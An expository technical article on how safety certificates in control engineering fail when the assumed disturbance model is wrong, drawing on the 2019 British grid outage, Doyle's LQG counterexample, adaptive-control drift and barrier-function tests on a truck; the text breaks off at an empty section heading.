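# What happens to safety certificates when the assumed disturbance model is wrong

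## What a safety certificate promises and what it assumes

A safety certificate is a proof, or a statistical bound, that a system stays safe as long as stated assumptions hold. Control engineers write such proofs for aircraft, robots and power networks, and researchers now seek them for image classifiers and for agents built on language models. Many of the assumptions concern disturbances, meaning anything that affects the system but that its controller does not choose, such as wind, sensor noise or a user's message. Nobody can list every disturbance in advance, so the proof assumes they come from a particular set or probability distribution, called the disturbance model. If the actual disturbances don't fit that model, the proof is still mathematically valid but may no longer apply to the system.

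Britain's electricity grid was running under a guarantee of this kind on 9 August 2019. Its operator had to hold enough reserve power to keep the grid's frequency, nominally 50 hertz, within limits after the loss of the largest single source. According to the energy regulator's report, Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), the largest source that afternoon was a group of generators supplying 969 megawatts, and the operator held enough reserve to cover a loss of 1,000 megawatts. At 16:52 lightning struck a transmission line north of London. About 150 megawatts of small generators shut down, as engineers expect after a strike, but an offshore wind farm and a steam turbine failed at almost the same moment, removing another 981 megawatts. The falling frequency then tripped about 350 megawatts more, bringing the total loss to 1,481 megawatts within about a second, according to the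 grid operator's own investigation, ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). The reserves stopped the fall, but none remained when a gas turbine failed a minute after the strike. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and automatic relays cut off some 1.15 million customers. All of them had power again within 45 minutes.

In the vocabulary of certificates, the plant is the system being controlled, here the network with its generators and customers. The controller is the rule that chooses the plant's inputs, here the control room and its automatic reserves. The disturbance was a sudden loss of generation. A disturbance model that takes the form of a set is called an uncertainty set, and the certificate must hold for every disturbance in it. The grid's uncertainty set contained losses of up to 1,000 megawatts. The safe set is the set of states the system is meant to stay in,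 here roughly those with a frequency of at least 49.5 hertz. The fallback is a predefined action for when the certificate no longer covers what is happening, and here it was cutting customers off.

Fallbacks differ in how much they assume. The relays at 48.8 hertz respond to a drop in frequency, whatever its cause. In robotics, the fallback is often part of the certificate itself. The controller in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) plans so that a fallback manoeuvre into a recovery set is always available. The controller in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) switches to a backup policy only when the normal policy would lead to unsafe behaviour. Engineers compute manoeuvres like these from a disturbance model, so if that model is wrong, the fallback may be wrong too.

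### A conditional statement

Write W for the uncertainty set and S for the safe set. A worst-case certificate then has the form:

*If the system starts in S and every disturbance lies in W, the state stays in S for all time.*

Sometimes the certificate covers only some starting states in S. A conditional guarantee like this is false only if the disturbances stay in W and the state still leaves S. If a disturbance falls outside W, the certificate implies neither that the state will stay in S nor that it will leave.

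*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) examines this problem in software generated automatically from a specification of the form "assumption implies guarantee". One example is a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane appears, the specification no longer requires anything, and the system may stop serving any plane at all. Ignoring one plane or responding a little more slowly would be better, but all these outcomes satisfy the specification equally. A system can also meet its specification by making the assumption false. For example, the assumption might be that requests keep coming forever but that no request repeats before the system has granted the last one. If the system never grants anything, its environment cannot satisfy both conditions.

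By the same logic, the power cut did not refute the grid's certificate. ESO, the grid operator, simulated a loss of 1,000 megawatts under that afternoon's conditions and found that the frequency would have stayed above 49.5 hertz. An earlier measurement is consistent with the operator's simulation. On 1 July 2019, with demand and inertia close to those of 9 August, a cable from Belgium failed while importing 1,000 megawatts, and the frequency stayed above 49.5 hertz. Ofgem found no breach of the operator's requirements that had contributed to the outage, but it judged the margins narrow and very sensitive to small changes in key assumptions.

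The conditions therefore matter to people other than engineers. Roboticists usually call them the operational design domain, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes as a "social contract" between operator, public and policymakers, since it fixes when the robot is required to operate safely. Besides limits on disturbances, the conditions also include the controller acting as it does in the model. On 9 August, by Ofgem's count, the fastest reserves delivered 17 per cent less than they should have. Ofgem did not believe that better delivery would have been enough to prevent the disconnection, whereas MacIver et al. (2021), in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*, hold that it could have prevented widespread disconnection.

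A system may still avoid harm when its certificate's assumptions fail. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) fitted a simulated racing car with a shield, a filter that blocks actions the certificate does not cover. They built permissive and cautious versions of the shield for a tyre friction of 1.05, then lowered the friction to 0.6 without adjusting either. At the original friction, the car had no crashes in 60 laps with either version. At the lower friction, it crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive shield, in none with the cautious one, and every time with no shield. The experiment is small, and Borquez and Fisac call it preliminary. The certificate was void for both shields at the lower friction, and whether the car crashed depended on how much margin each shield had left, which no proof had promised.

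### One example in full

Take a plant whose state is a single number x, say the deviation of a temperature from its target. At each step the controller removes a fifth of the deviation and the disturbance w adds something:

x(next) = 0.8x + w, with |w| at most 1.

The certificate is that |x| never exceeds 5 if it starts there. The proof takes one line: if |x| is at most 5, then the next |x| is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1, which is 5 again. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, prove the general version for systems with many state variables. If the dynamics shrink a suitable set by a factor λ at each step, and the disturbance adds at most ν times that set, then ν/(1 − λ) times the set is one that the state cannot leave. Here that gives 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. (For more complicated plants engineers often use a barrier function, a function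 of the state whose behaviour over time proves that the system stays in the safe set.)

No smaller bound would hold, because a constant disturbance of w = 1 takes the state from 0 through 1, 1.8 and 2.44 and eventually arbitrarily close to 5. *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (2015) uses the term "minimal invariant set" for the states that a bounded disturbance can reach from the origin, which here is the interval from −5 to 5.

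### Wrong size

Suppose |w| can actually reach 1.5. The same calculation then gives a bound of 1.5/0.2 = 7.5, so the bound grows by 50%, in proportion to the disturbance. The mistake is harmless if the equipment tolerates a deviation of 10, but if 5 is a hard limit, a constant disturbance of 1.5 makes the deviation exceed it at the fifth step.

A slightly larger disturbance can invalidate every certificate while barely changing the plant's behaviour. With a hard limit of 5 and |w| up to 1.01, the states reachable in the long run extend to 5.05. A theorem of Wang and Axehill then implies that no starting state has a certificate any more, even though the true overshoot could never be more than 1 per cent.

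Assuming a larger set of disturbances from the start has drawbacks. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, a larger uncertainty set makes the controller more cautious in normal operation, while a smaller one makes it quicker to trigger the fallback. On the British grid, covering more disturbances costs money. Since the 2019 power cut, the operator has had to set out in an annual report which frequency risks it secures the network against, a requirement that Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) traces to the power cut. The *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), by the present operator, NESO, recommended covering the loss of any single large unit and taking no extra action to cover all simultaneous losses, because the market could not supply the fast reserves needed. It estimated that this policy would cost £173 million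 a year and that the frequency would reach 48.8 hertz once in 30 years. The grid's uncertainty set therefore still excludes events like the 2019 power cut, but the operator now publishes that decision along with an estimated probability.

The size of a disturbance can also be measured in different ways, so two certificates can give the same bound but cover different disturbances. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) limits the total disturbance over time and sets no separate limit on each step. In the scalar example, starting from zero, a total limit of 5 certifies that |x| is at most 5, just as the limit of 1 per step does. But the total limit allows a single shock of 5, which the per-step limit excludes, and it rules out a push of 1 lasting more than five steps.

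### Wrong structure

Now suppose the disturbance depends on the state, with w = 0.3x. This could be a heater that draws more power as the room gets warmer. The next state is then 0.8x + 0.3x = 1.1x, so a run that starts at x = 1 continues 1.1, 1.21, 1.331 and grows without limit.

| Step | State x | Disturbance w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 3.14 | 0.94 |
| 13 | 3.45 | 1.04 |
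| 16 | 4.59 | 1.38 |
| 17 | 5.05 | 1.52 |

Every disturbance up to step 12 lies inside the assumed set, so a check of the recorded sizes would have found nothing wrong. The disturbance first exceeds 1 at step 13, and the state first exceeds 5 at step 17. The disturbance had to exceed its bound first, because the certificate rules out a state beyond 5 unless some earlier disturbance has exceeded 1. An observer who knows the factor 0.8 can calculate each w once the next state is known, and so detects the violation at step 14, three steps before the state exceeds 5. In real plants there may be less warning, or w may be impossible to calculate.

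Widening W does not help, because the disturbance grows with the state. An engineer who observes a disturbance of 1.5 and sets W to 1.5 gets a bound of 7.5, but at 7.5 the disturbance is 2.25, which requires a bound of 11.25, and each new bound requires a larger one. It helps to include this dependence in the model. Wang and Axehill use one set for disturbances that add to the state and another for uncertainty that multiplies it. If |w| ≤ 1 + d|x|, the bound becomes 1/(0.2 − d), which is 10 for d = 0.1 and 20 for d = 0.15, and no bound exists at d = 0.2. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) makes an allowance of this form, a constant plus a term proportional to the size of the state.

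The grid also had a structural problem, in that its own state could cause disturbances. The 350 megawatts tripped because the frequency was falling. Ofgem also calculated that a hypothetical fault on the double line serving the 969-megawatt group would have caused small generators to shut down, raising the total loss to at least 1,600 megawatts. The reserves could cover the loss of the largest single source, but not the additional losses that its failure would trigger.

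### Wrong distribution

A worst-case certificate covers every disturbance in W, however unlikely, and needs no probabilities. A probabilistic certificate bounds the chance of failure, often with a supermartingale (a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value). It gives tighter limits but depends on how the disturbances are distributed. The robot-arm controller in *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) can have either kind of certificate. If the limit on how fast the disturbance changes is known, the guarantee is absolute. If that limit is estimated from recent data, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, provided that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

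That proviso can fail even when every individual measurement looks right. Suppose w in the scalar example is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, independently at each step. Pushes in opposite directions mostly cancel, and in the long run the state's magnitude exceeds 3 in fewer than one step in a thousand, so a designer might reasonably certify a bound of 3 instead of 5. If w is instead drawn once from the same distribution and held constant, the state settles at 5w, whose magnitude exceeds 3 with a probability of 40 per cent. Measurements of w pooled from many such plants would give the same histogram as before. The worst-case bound of 5 still holds because w stays within its interval, but the bound of 3 fails because it assumed that the steps were independent.

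The distribution of rare events is hard to get right even with years of records. When NESO reviewed its data on simultaneous losses, it raised its estimate of their probability. This was the main reason its estimate for a fall to 49.2 hertz went from once in 29 years to once in 23.

### An adversary who has seen the defence

An attacker can choose the disturbance based on the certificate. If the designer certified a bound of 3, an attacker who controls w can choose w = 1 every time, and the state passes 3 at the fifth step. The random model allows each of these pushes, but the certificate's probability doesn't apply to the attacker because it assumes that w is random. The worst-case bound of 5 still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on how w is chosen. The standard method therefore already treats the environment as an adversary, as Bloem and colleagues point out for synthesis, but only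 as one that keeps to the assumptions.

Real attackers have no reason to stay within the disturbance model that a certificate assumes. Security researchers therefore state a threat model, their field's version of a disturbance model, which describes what they assume an attacker can change or see. An attacker who knows the threat model will look for something it leaves out. In the scalar example, the controller removes a fifth of the deviation that its sensor reports. If an attacker leaves the physical push alone but falsifies the sensor, so that a true deviation of x reads as −0.5x, the controller adds a tenth of x instead of removing a fifth. The state then grows by a factor of 1.1, as it did with w = 0.3x. An engineer watching only the physical push would find it within its limit of 1 the whole time.

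## Optimal controllers that a small modelling error makes unstable

An error in the model of the plant can destabilise a system just as the falsified sensor did, and the error can be much smaller. In the 1970s many engineers designed controllers by writing down a linear model of the plant and a penalty function, then computing the controller with the lowest expected penalty. When the controller could measure the whole state, it was proven to tolerate large modelling errors. John Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) showed by counterexample that the more practical version, which works from a few noisy measurements, has no guaranteed tolerance for modelling errors.

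### What the regulator guarantees

The version with full measurement is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. Its model is linear, so the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and the input u. Its cost function adds up squared deviations and squared inputs over time, with weights that the designer picks. The best controller sets the input to a fixed weighted sum of the state variables.

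Engineers use two margins to describe how much modelling error a control loop tolerates. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's response to its input can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, as a fraction of a cycle. An LQR loop with one input stays stable for any gain factor above 1/2 (a reduction of 6 decibels). If the gain matches the model, the loop tolerates an extra lag of up to 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle.

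Both numbers follow from an inequality that Rudolf Kalman proved in the 1960s. If we cut the loop at the plant's input and send in a sine wave, the wave comes back multiplied by a complex number −L, which describes the change in its size and timing. The closed loop is on the edge of instability if the wave returns unchanged, so that L = −1. Kalman showed that with LQR, L is always at least a distance of 1 from −1. If the true gain is m times the modelled one, the loop is on the edge when L = −1/m. L cannot reach that point for any m above 1/2, because the point is then less than 1 from −1. With an extra lag of φ, the point L would have to reach is 2 sin(φ/2) from −1, which is less than 1 until φ reaches 60 degrees.

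The same guarantee can be stated as an uncertainty set. In MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), the plant's true response is 1 + δ times the modelled one, where δ is a complex number that can vary with frequency. The guarantee covers every δ whose real part is at least −0.5. Flight-control engineers still use this guarantee. In *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), which deals with an unwanted rolling motion of aircraft, it provides margins at every flight condition without a separate analysis of each. However, it applies only at the plant's inputs, and in the same design a disturbance estimator puts a finite upper limit on the gain of the yaw-rate measurement.

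Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) showed in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* that the guarantee holds for several inputs at once if the cost function penalises each input separately, but that the margins can become arbitrarily small if it also contains products of different inputs. The guarantee also doesn't cover an actuator that stops responding, because the gain then falls below 1/2. Much of their work grew out of a study for the Trident submarine's depth-keeping controller, where the loop became unstable if one of the two actuators saturated.

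### Doyle's two-state example

Few plants have a sensor for every state variable, so engineers usually estimate the state with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next state from the model, then corrects the prediction in proportion to the difference between the expected and actual measurements. Feeding this estimate to the LQR gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller, or LQG, which has the lowest expected cost if the model is right and the noise is Gaussian.

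Doyle's plant has two state variables and one sensor. Writing ′ for the rate of change,

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is noise of intensity σ that pushes both states at once, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The optimal controller minimizes q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², accumulated over time. Without control, the state grows exponentially.

The optimal controller sets the input to −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). Its filter corrects each estimate by d times the measurement error, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

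Now suppose that the true input gain is m, so that x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w, while the filter still predicts with a gain of 1. The two real states and the two estimates form a system of four variables. It is stable if every root of the following polynomial has a negative real part:

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + [1 − (m − 1)df]

The error m − 1 appears only in the last two coefficients, multiplied by df in both. The regulator gain f determines how large the inputs are, and therefore how wrong the filter's predictions are. The filter gain d determines how strongly the resulting measurement errors feed back into the estimates.

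Stability requires every coefficient to be positive. The constant term is positive only if m is below 1 + 1/(df), and the coefficient of s is positive only if m is above 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df). Both limits approach 1 as q and σ grow, so the designer's choice of weights can make the stable range of m arbitrarily narrow.

With q = σ = 1, both f and d are 4.24 and df is 17.9, which puts the upper limit on m at 1.056. Positive coefficients are necessary but not sufficient for stability, and the full Routh–Hurwitz test puts the lower limit at 0.921. The loop therefore becomes unstable if the true gain is about 6 per cent above or 8 per cent below the assumed value. A simulation with the correct gain would not reveal this, because at m = 1 the roots are −0.62 and −1.62, each occurring twice, so deviations die out without oscillating.

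If the controller could measure both states, the same plant and cost would give the polynomial s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, which is stable for every m above 2/f. The table compares the two cases.

| Weights (q = σ) | Stable gains, both states measured | Stable gains, Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 100 | above 0.16 | 0.938 to 1.007 |
| 1,000,000 | above 0.002 | 0.9990 to 1.000001 |

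Larger weights make the regulator with full measurement more tolerant, but they make the version with a filter far less tolerant of a gain that is too high. Doyle remarked that engineers had often treated such weights as an informal way to make a design less sensitive. Small weights also leave little room for a higher gain in this example, because f and d are always above 4 and the upper limit therefore can't exceed 1.0625.

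Lehtomaki and colleagues showed that the old guaranteed margins of 60 degrees and 6 decibels still hold at a point inside the controller, between the regulator and the filter. This is of little use, because real errors occur at the plant's input. They proved the same margins at the input only for a filter that uses the plant's true, altered model, and an engineer who had that model would not need the margins.

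Doyle's result shows that no margin holds for all LQG controllers. Individual designs can still be robust, so engineers must check each one. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) derives a bound on the mismatch that a given LQG design tolerates, and the bound depends on the plant and the weights. Fragile designs also occur in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) reports that when physicists computed LQG controllers for the mirrors of the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, every one that beat the hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had a poor phase margin.

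Learning the controller from data doesn't avoid the problem. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) turns a version of Doyle's example, sampled ten times a second, into a learning task. A successful learner would approach the optimal controller, which is stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on the extra cost that any method of learning a linear controller from recorded data must incur. On a variant of Doyle's plant, the fragility means that learning requires far more data.

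### Proving stability for a whole set

Doyle ends his note by suggesting that designers add fictitious noise when they compute the filter, giving up some optimality for a larger stability margin. The more general repair was to define a set of possible plants and prove stability for every plant in it. To do this, engineers split the closed loop into two parts, Δ and M. Δ is the modelling error, and they assume only a maximum size for it. M is the rest of the loop, which takes the output of Δ as its input and produces the input to Δ.

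The small-gain condition requires the product of the gains of M and Δ to be below 1 at every frequency. Any signal then shrinks on each pass around the loop and dies out. If the largest gain of M is g, the loop is stable for every stable error Δ whose gain is below 1/g.

In Doyle's example with unit weights, Δ is m − 1 and the gain of M at frequency ω is 17.9 × √(1 + 4ω²)/(1 + 3ω² + ω⁴). The gain peaks at 17.9 when ω = 0. The condition therefore guarantees stability for every input error smaller than 1/17.9, or 5.6 per cent, including errors that vary with frequency, such as a small neglected lag. The bound cannot be larger, because a constant gain 5.6 per cent too high already puts the loop on the edge of instability.

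Adding a limit on the largest gain (an "H-infinity bound") to the LQG optimisation produced LIGO controllers that had better margins and still took the noise into account.

With several inputs, the small-gain condition can be far too cautious, because it allows for errors that engineers may have good reason to exclude. An example from Lehtomaki and colleagues has two inputs, the second of which also acts on the first state with 50 times the strength:

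x₁′ = −x₁ + u₁ + 50u₂

x₂′ = −x₂ + u₂

The controller sets u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂. Suppose each actuator has its own gain error, δ₁ and δ₂, and neither affects the other. The two states then decay at rates of 2 + δ₁ and 2 + δ₂, so the loop is stable for any errors smaller than 200 per cent. But the largest gain of M is 14.4, so the small-gain condition guarantees stability only for errors up to 6.9 per cent.

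The structured singular value, μ, closes this gap by restricting the errors to a specified form. *The Complex Structured Singular Value* (Packard and Doyle, 1993) defines μ as 1 divided by the size of the smallest error of that form that would make the loop unstable, or zero if no such error exists. For two independent errors in this example, the largest value of μ over all frequencies is 1/2, which gives the correct limit of 200 per cent. If Δ can be any matrix, μ equals the largest gain of M, and the test reduces to the small-gain condition.

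For larger systems μ is hard to compute exactly, so engineers use upper and lower bounds. Changing the units of each channel can tighten the upper bound without changing μ. In the example, this can make the factor of 50 as small as one likes, which brings the upper bound down to 1/2.

*Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992) gives an exact condition for stability over the set of errors the engineer has chosen. If the errors are linear, don't change over time and have a size of at most 1, a loop that is stable without error is stable for the whole set if and only if μ stays below 1 at every frequency. The guarantee does not cover errors outside that set. In the two-input example, suppose 8 per cent of the first command leaks into the second actuator with its sign reversed. The factor of 50 turns this into a feedback four times as strong as the first command, and the loop reaches the edge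 of instability. For leaks that vary with frequency, Lehtomaki and colleagues put the tolerance at about 7 per cent. An engineer who had allowed only for independent errors would have a correct certificate for errors of up to 200 per cent, but an 8 per cent leak could still destabilise the plant.

Testing one channel at a time would not reveal this weakness, but American military specifications for flight control prescribed such tests, with all other channels held at their nominal values. Lehtomaki and colleagues pointed out that aircraft vary mainly in how strongly their control surfaces act at different speeds and altitudes, and that this variation affects every channel at once. They also complained that "there is no 'truth in modeling' law in systems theory", so models rarely come with the range of inputs for which they are valid.

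Smith and Doyle also acknowledged that the theory of robust control, the field that grew out of these methods, makes "no statements about the performance or the stability of the actual physical system".

### Adaptive controllers and fast dynamics

Adaptive control seemed to avoid the need for an accurate model, because an adaptive controller can start with a poor one and improve by changing its own gains as it runs. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved adaptive schemes stable for plants with unknown parameters. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the number of the plant's poles (roots like those in Doyle's polynomial, each describing a mode of response) and knew exactly how many more poles than zeros it had. Real plants break the second assumption because they have fast modes that nobody models, such as sensor lag or structural flexing.

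In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated adaptive control of a plant with such modes. Their controller assumes the plant has a single pole, at −1. The simulated plant had two more, at −15 ± 2i, which are strongly damped and fifteen times as fast. The controller sets the plant's input to k₁ times the reference signal plus k₂ times the measured output, and adjusts both gains according to the difference between the output and that of an ideal model.

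The extra poles would hardly affect a controller with fixed gains. The simulations started with k₂ = −0.65, and the loop with fixed gains becomes unstable only when k₂ drops below about −17. The single-pole model has no such limit, so nothing in the adaptation rule stops k₂ from falling below −17.

A reference signal containing a sine wave of 16.1 radians per second made the system unstable, but one of 8 radians per second did not. At 16.1, the extra poles delay the response by half a cycle, so the correction has the wrong sign and strengthens the oscillation. A designer can keep such frequencies out of the reference signal, but disturbances were more troubling. With a constant reference and a small sine wave of 8 radians per second added to the output, the output seemed to settle while k₂ kept drifting until the loop became unstable.

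The drift comes from the adaptation rule, which multiplies the error by the measured output and adds up the result over time. The disturbance is present in both, so the product contains the square of a sine wave. Its average is positive, so the sum grows for as long as the disturbance lasts. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure varies with the inverse square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance makes it four times as long. Even a constant disturbance eventually caused instability. The output showed little sign of trouble until late in the run, but a plot of k₂ would have shown the drift throughout.

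The proofs were correct, but their assumptions excluded both the extra poles and the disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should consider the published schemes only where something else could guarantee stability, such as a switch to a backup controller already known to be stable. The backup controller's guarantee does not depend on the adaptive controller's assumptions.

Karl Johan Åström replied in the same issue, accepting the simulations but offering another explanation. A constant reference signal contains only enough information to determine one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. The pairs of gains that fit the data equally well therefore formed a line, and a disturbance could push the gains along it. A strong enough reference signal at a low frequency would prevent this. Åström summed up the rule as "don't fit a model to bad data". If the operator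 can't choose the reference, the controller can check how informative its signals are, then add test signals or stop adapting when they are poor.

Rohrs and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They agreed that informative signals help, but warned that the system could still tolerate extremely little modelling error. They also noted that the inputs that destabilised their system were informative by the usual measure, but at the wrong frequencies. Åström's remedy therefore depends on an assumption about which frequencies the signals contain, though a controller can check this while it runs.

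Later work changed the adaptation rule. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a rule that keeps the adjustable gains within a bounded region, and proves robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants when the controller can measure every state. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, proves a similar result under the same condition. The LQR guarantee also required the controller to measure every state, which it cannot do in Doyle's example.

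### What data can refute

If a guarantee covers only the chosen set, engineers need a way to tell whether the real plant belongs to it. Smith and Doyle's test checks whether any error in the assumed error set, together with any noise in the assumed noise set, would produce exactly the recorded inputs and outputs. If no such combination exists, the model is wrong. Otherwise, the model is consistent with the data, but a further experiment might still refute it. They therefore considered "model validation" a misleading name, because data can only invalidate a model. Their test uses frequency measurements. In *A time-domain approach to model validation*, Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994) developed one that uses recorded signals directly.

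Passing the test can be very weak evidence for a model, because a record rarely shows whether a discrepancy comes from noise or from an error in the plant model. In the previous section's heater example, the first four states were 1, 1.1, 1.21 and 1.331. The assumed model, x(next) = 0.8x + w, fits them with disturbances of 0.30 to 0.36, well within the limit of 1. A plant with x(next) = 1.1x and no disturbance fits them equally well, but no certificate could hold for it. Smith and Doyle note that engineers run many experiments to separate the two causes, for example by changing the input to see whether the discrepancy changes too.

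Some current methods keep every model that the data do not rule out. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes one, which adjusts the targets given to a controller and rules out only the models that would need disturbances larger than an assumed bound to fit the recorded data. For the four states above and a bound of 1, it would keep every factor between 0.27 and 1.93. Since some of these exceed 1, no certificate could hold for all of them, and the engineer would learn that the data are insufficient. The bound of 1 is still an assumption, and a smaller one would rule out more models without any new evidence.

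Estimating the bound from data doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025) compute the smallest uncertainty set that could explain the recorded data, and prove that more data can enlarge this set but never shrink it. In the scalar example, with the factor fixed at 0.8, the smallest bound is 0.36 after three steps and 0.94 after thirteen. If an engineer had certified the plant using the bound of 0.36, the model would have fit every measurement up to then, but the next measurement would have refuted it.

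Smith and Doyle also suggested running their test continuously on a system in service. The test computes how much error and noise must be included in the model to account for the latest data. Gradual wear might appear as a slow rise in that amount, and a sudden failure as a jump.

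## Robots pushed harder than their certificate allows

A stable robot can still hit a wall, because stability only means that deviations die out. To rule out collisions, roboticists often use a control barrier function, which is a barrier function for a system whose inputs a controller can choose. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) attributes the recent interest in them partly to autonomous systems that must work in unknown and unstructured surroundings. A disturbance model is also more likely to be wrong in such surroundings.

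### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h gives every state a number, which is at least 0 in the safe set and negative outside it. For a truck following a car, h could be the gap between them minus the smallest safe gap at their current speeds. The controller has to choose inputs for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. This lets h fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly near 0, and at 0 it may not fall at all. If h starts at 1 and α = 1, then h is at least e^(−t) at time t, so it never reaches 0. (Stochastic barrier certificates instead bound the probability of leaving the safe set.)

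Engineers usually build the condition into a shield. The shield passes on the normal controller's command if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does.

Now suppose that the robot receives the input u + d instead of u, perhaps because a motor is weak or the brakes respond late. Write L_g h for the amount that one unit of input adds to dh/dt. In the worst case, the disturbance leaves

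dh/dt ≥ −αh − ‖L_g h‖ ‖d‖

where the bars denote size. When h = 0 the right-hand side can be negative, so h can fall below 0 and the proof no longer works.

The consequences can be drastic, as Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, show with a system that has one state variable:

dx/dt = −x + x²(u + d)

The safe set is x ≤ 2, so h = 2 − x. Without a disturbance, the controller can leave u at 0 because x shrinks by itself. With a constant disturbance d and u = 0, x grows whenever it is above 1/d. Starting from the boundary, x = 2, the state therefore decays to 0 if d is 0.49 but grows without limit if d is 0.51. If d is 1, x becomes infinite after 0.69 units of time.

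### A margin for disturbances

Kolathaya and Ames' remedy is to demand more of the controller than the barrier condition does. The new condition, for the system without disturbance, is

dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε

where the designer chooses the positive number ε. A smaller ε means a larger margin. With the disturbance included, the controller now guarantees

dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε − ‖L_g h‖ ‖d‖

Completing the square turns the last two terms into (‖L_g h‖ − ε‖d‖/2)²/ε − ε‖d‖²/4. The squared part is never negative, so

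dh/dt ≥ −αh − ε‖d‖²/4

The right-hand side is 0 when h = −ε‖d‖²/(4α), so h cannot fall below that value if ‖d‖ is the disturbance's maximum size. The state may leave the safe set, but it stays in a larger set whose size depends on the disturbance, a property called input-to-state safety. With α = ε = 1, h can fall to −0.25 under a disturbance of size 1 and to −1 under a disturbance of size 2.

In the example, the margin gives the controller u = −x², and a disturbance of 1 can then push x no further than 2.25. This bound is pessimistic, because at x = 2 the new controller can withstand any disturbance below 4.5.

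The designer can build the controller without knowing the size of the disturbance, which is needed only to work out how far h might fall. Other margins share this advantage. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) compares the squared margin with a linear one, γ‖L_g h‖, and recommends combining the two. The linear margin cancels any disturbance up to γ, so the original safe set stays safe, but above γ it gives no general guarantee. The table shows the lowest h that each margin permits when α, ε and γ are all 1.

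| Largest disturbance | Squared margin | Linear margin | Both margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | no limit | −0.25 |
| 3 | −2.25 | no limit | −1 |

### A truck with slow brakes

In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested the squared margin on a full-size truck without a trailer. The truck followed a car that braked hard, and they fed it a recording of the car's motion to make the runs comparable. They defined h as the gap between the vehicles minus the smallest safe gap.

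In simulation, a controller with the plain barrier condition kept h above 0. On the real truck, it consistently failed to do so because the truck's acceleration lagged behind the commands. The difference between commanded and actual acceleration reached about 4 m/s². This difference was hard to derive from a model, so the bound was set to 4.5 m/s² by rounding up the largest recorded value.

They then tried nine versions of the margin, with three runs each. With a constant ε of 4, h was guaranteed to stay above −202.5 metres, while the lowest value they measured was 1.02 metres. They call such guarantees "nearly meaningless". Reducing ε to 0.8 improved the guarantee to −40.5 metres, but the truck then followed 50 metres back instead of the intended 25. A margin that grows as the truck gets closer, an idea from *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*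 (2021), worked better. One version guaranteed that h would stay above −4.38 metres, and the truck followed less than 5 metres further back than intended.

None of the nine guarantees rules out a collision. The smallest safe gap once both vehicles have stopped is 2 metres, so a guarantee of h ≥ −4.38 metres still allows the truck to stop with its front 2.38 metres inside the car. The version with the best guarantee, −3.80 metres, had the lowest measured h, −1.27 metres, so a better guarantee did not mean a safer run. In five of the nine versions h never fell below 0, which is better than the theory guaranteed.

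### Where the margin does not help

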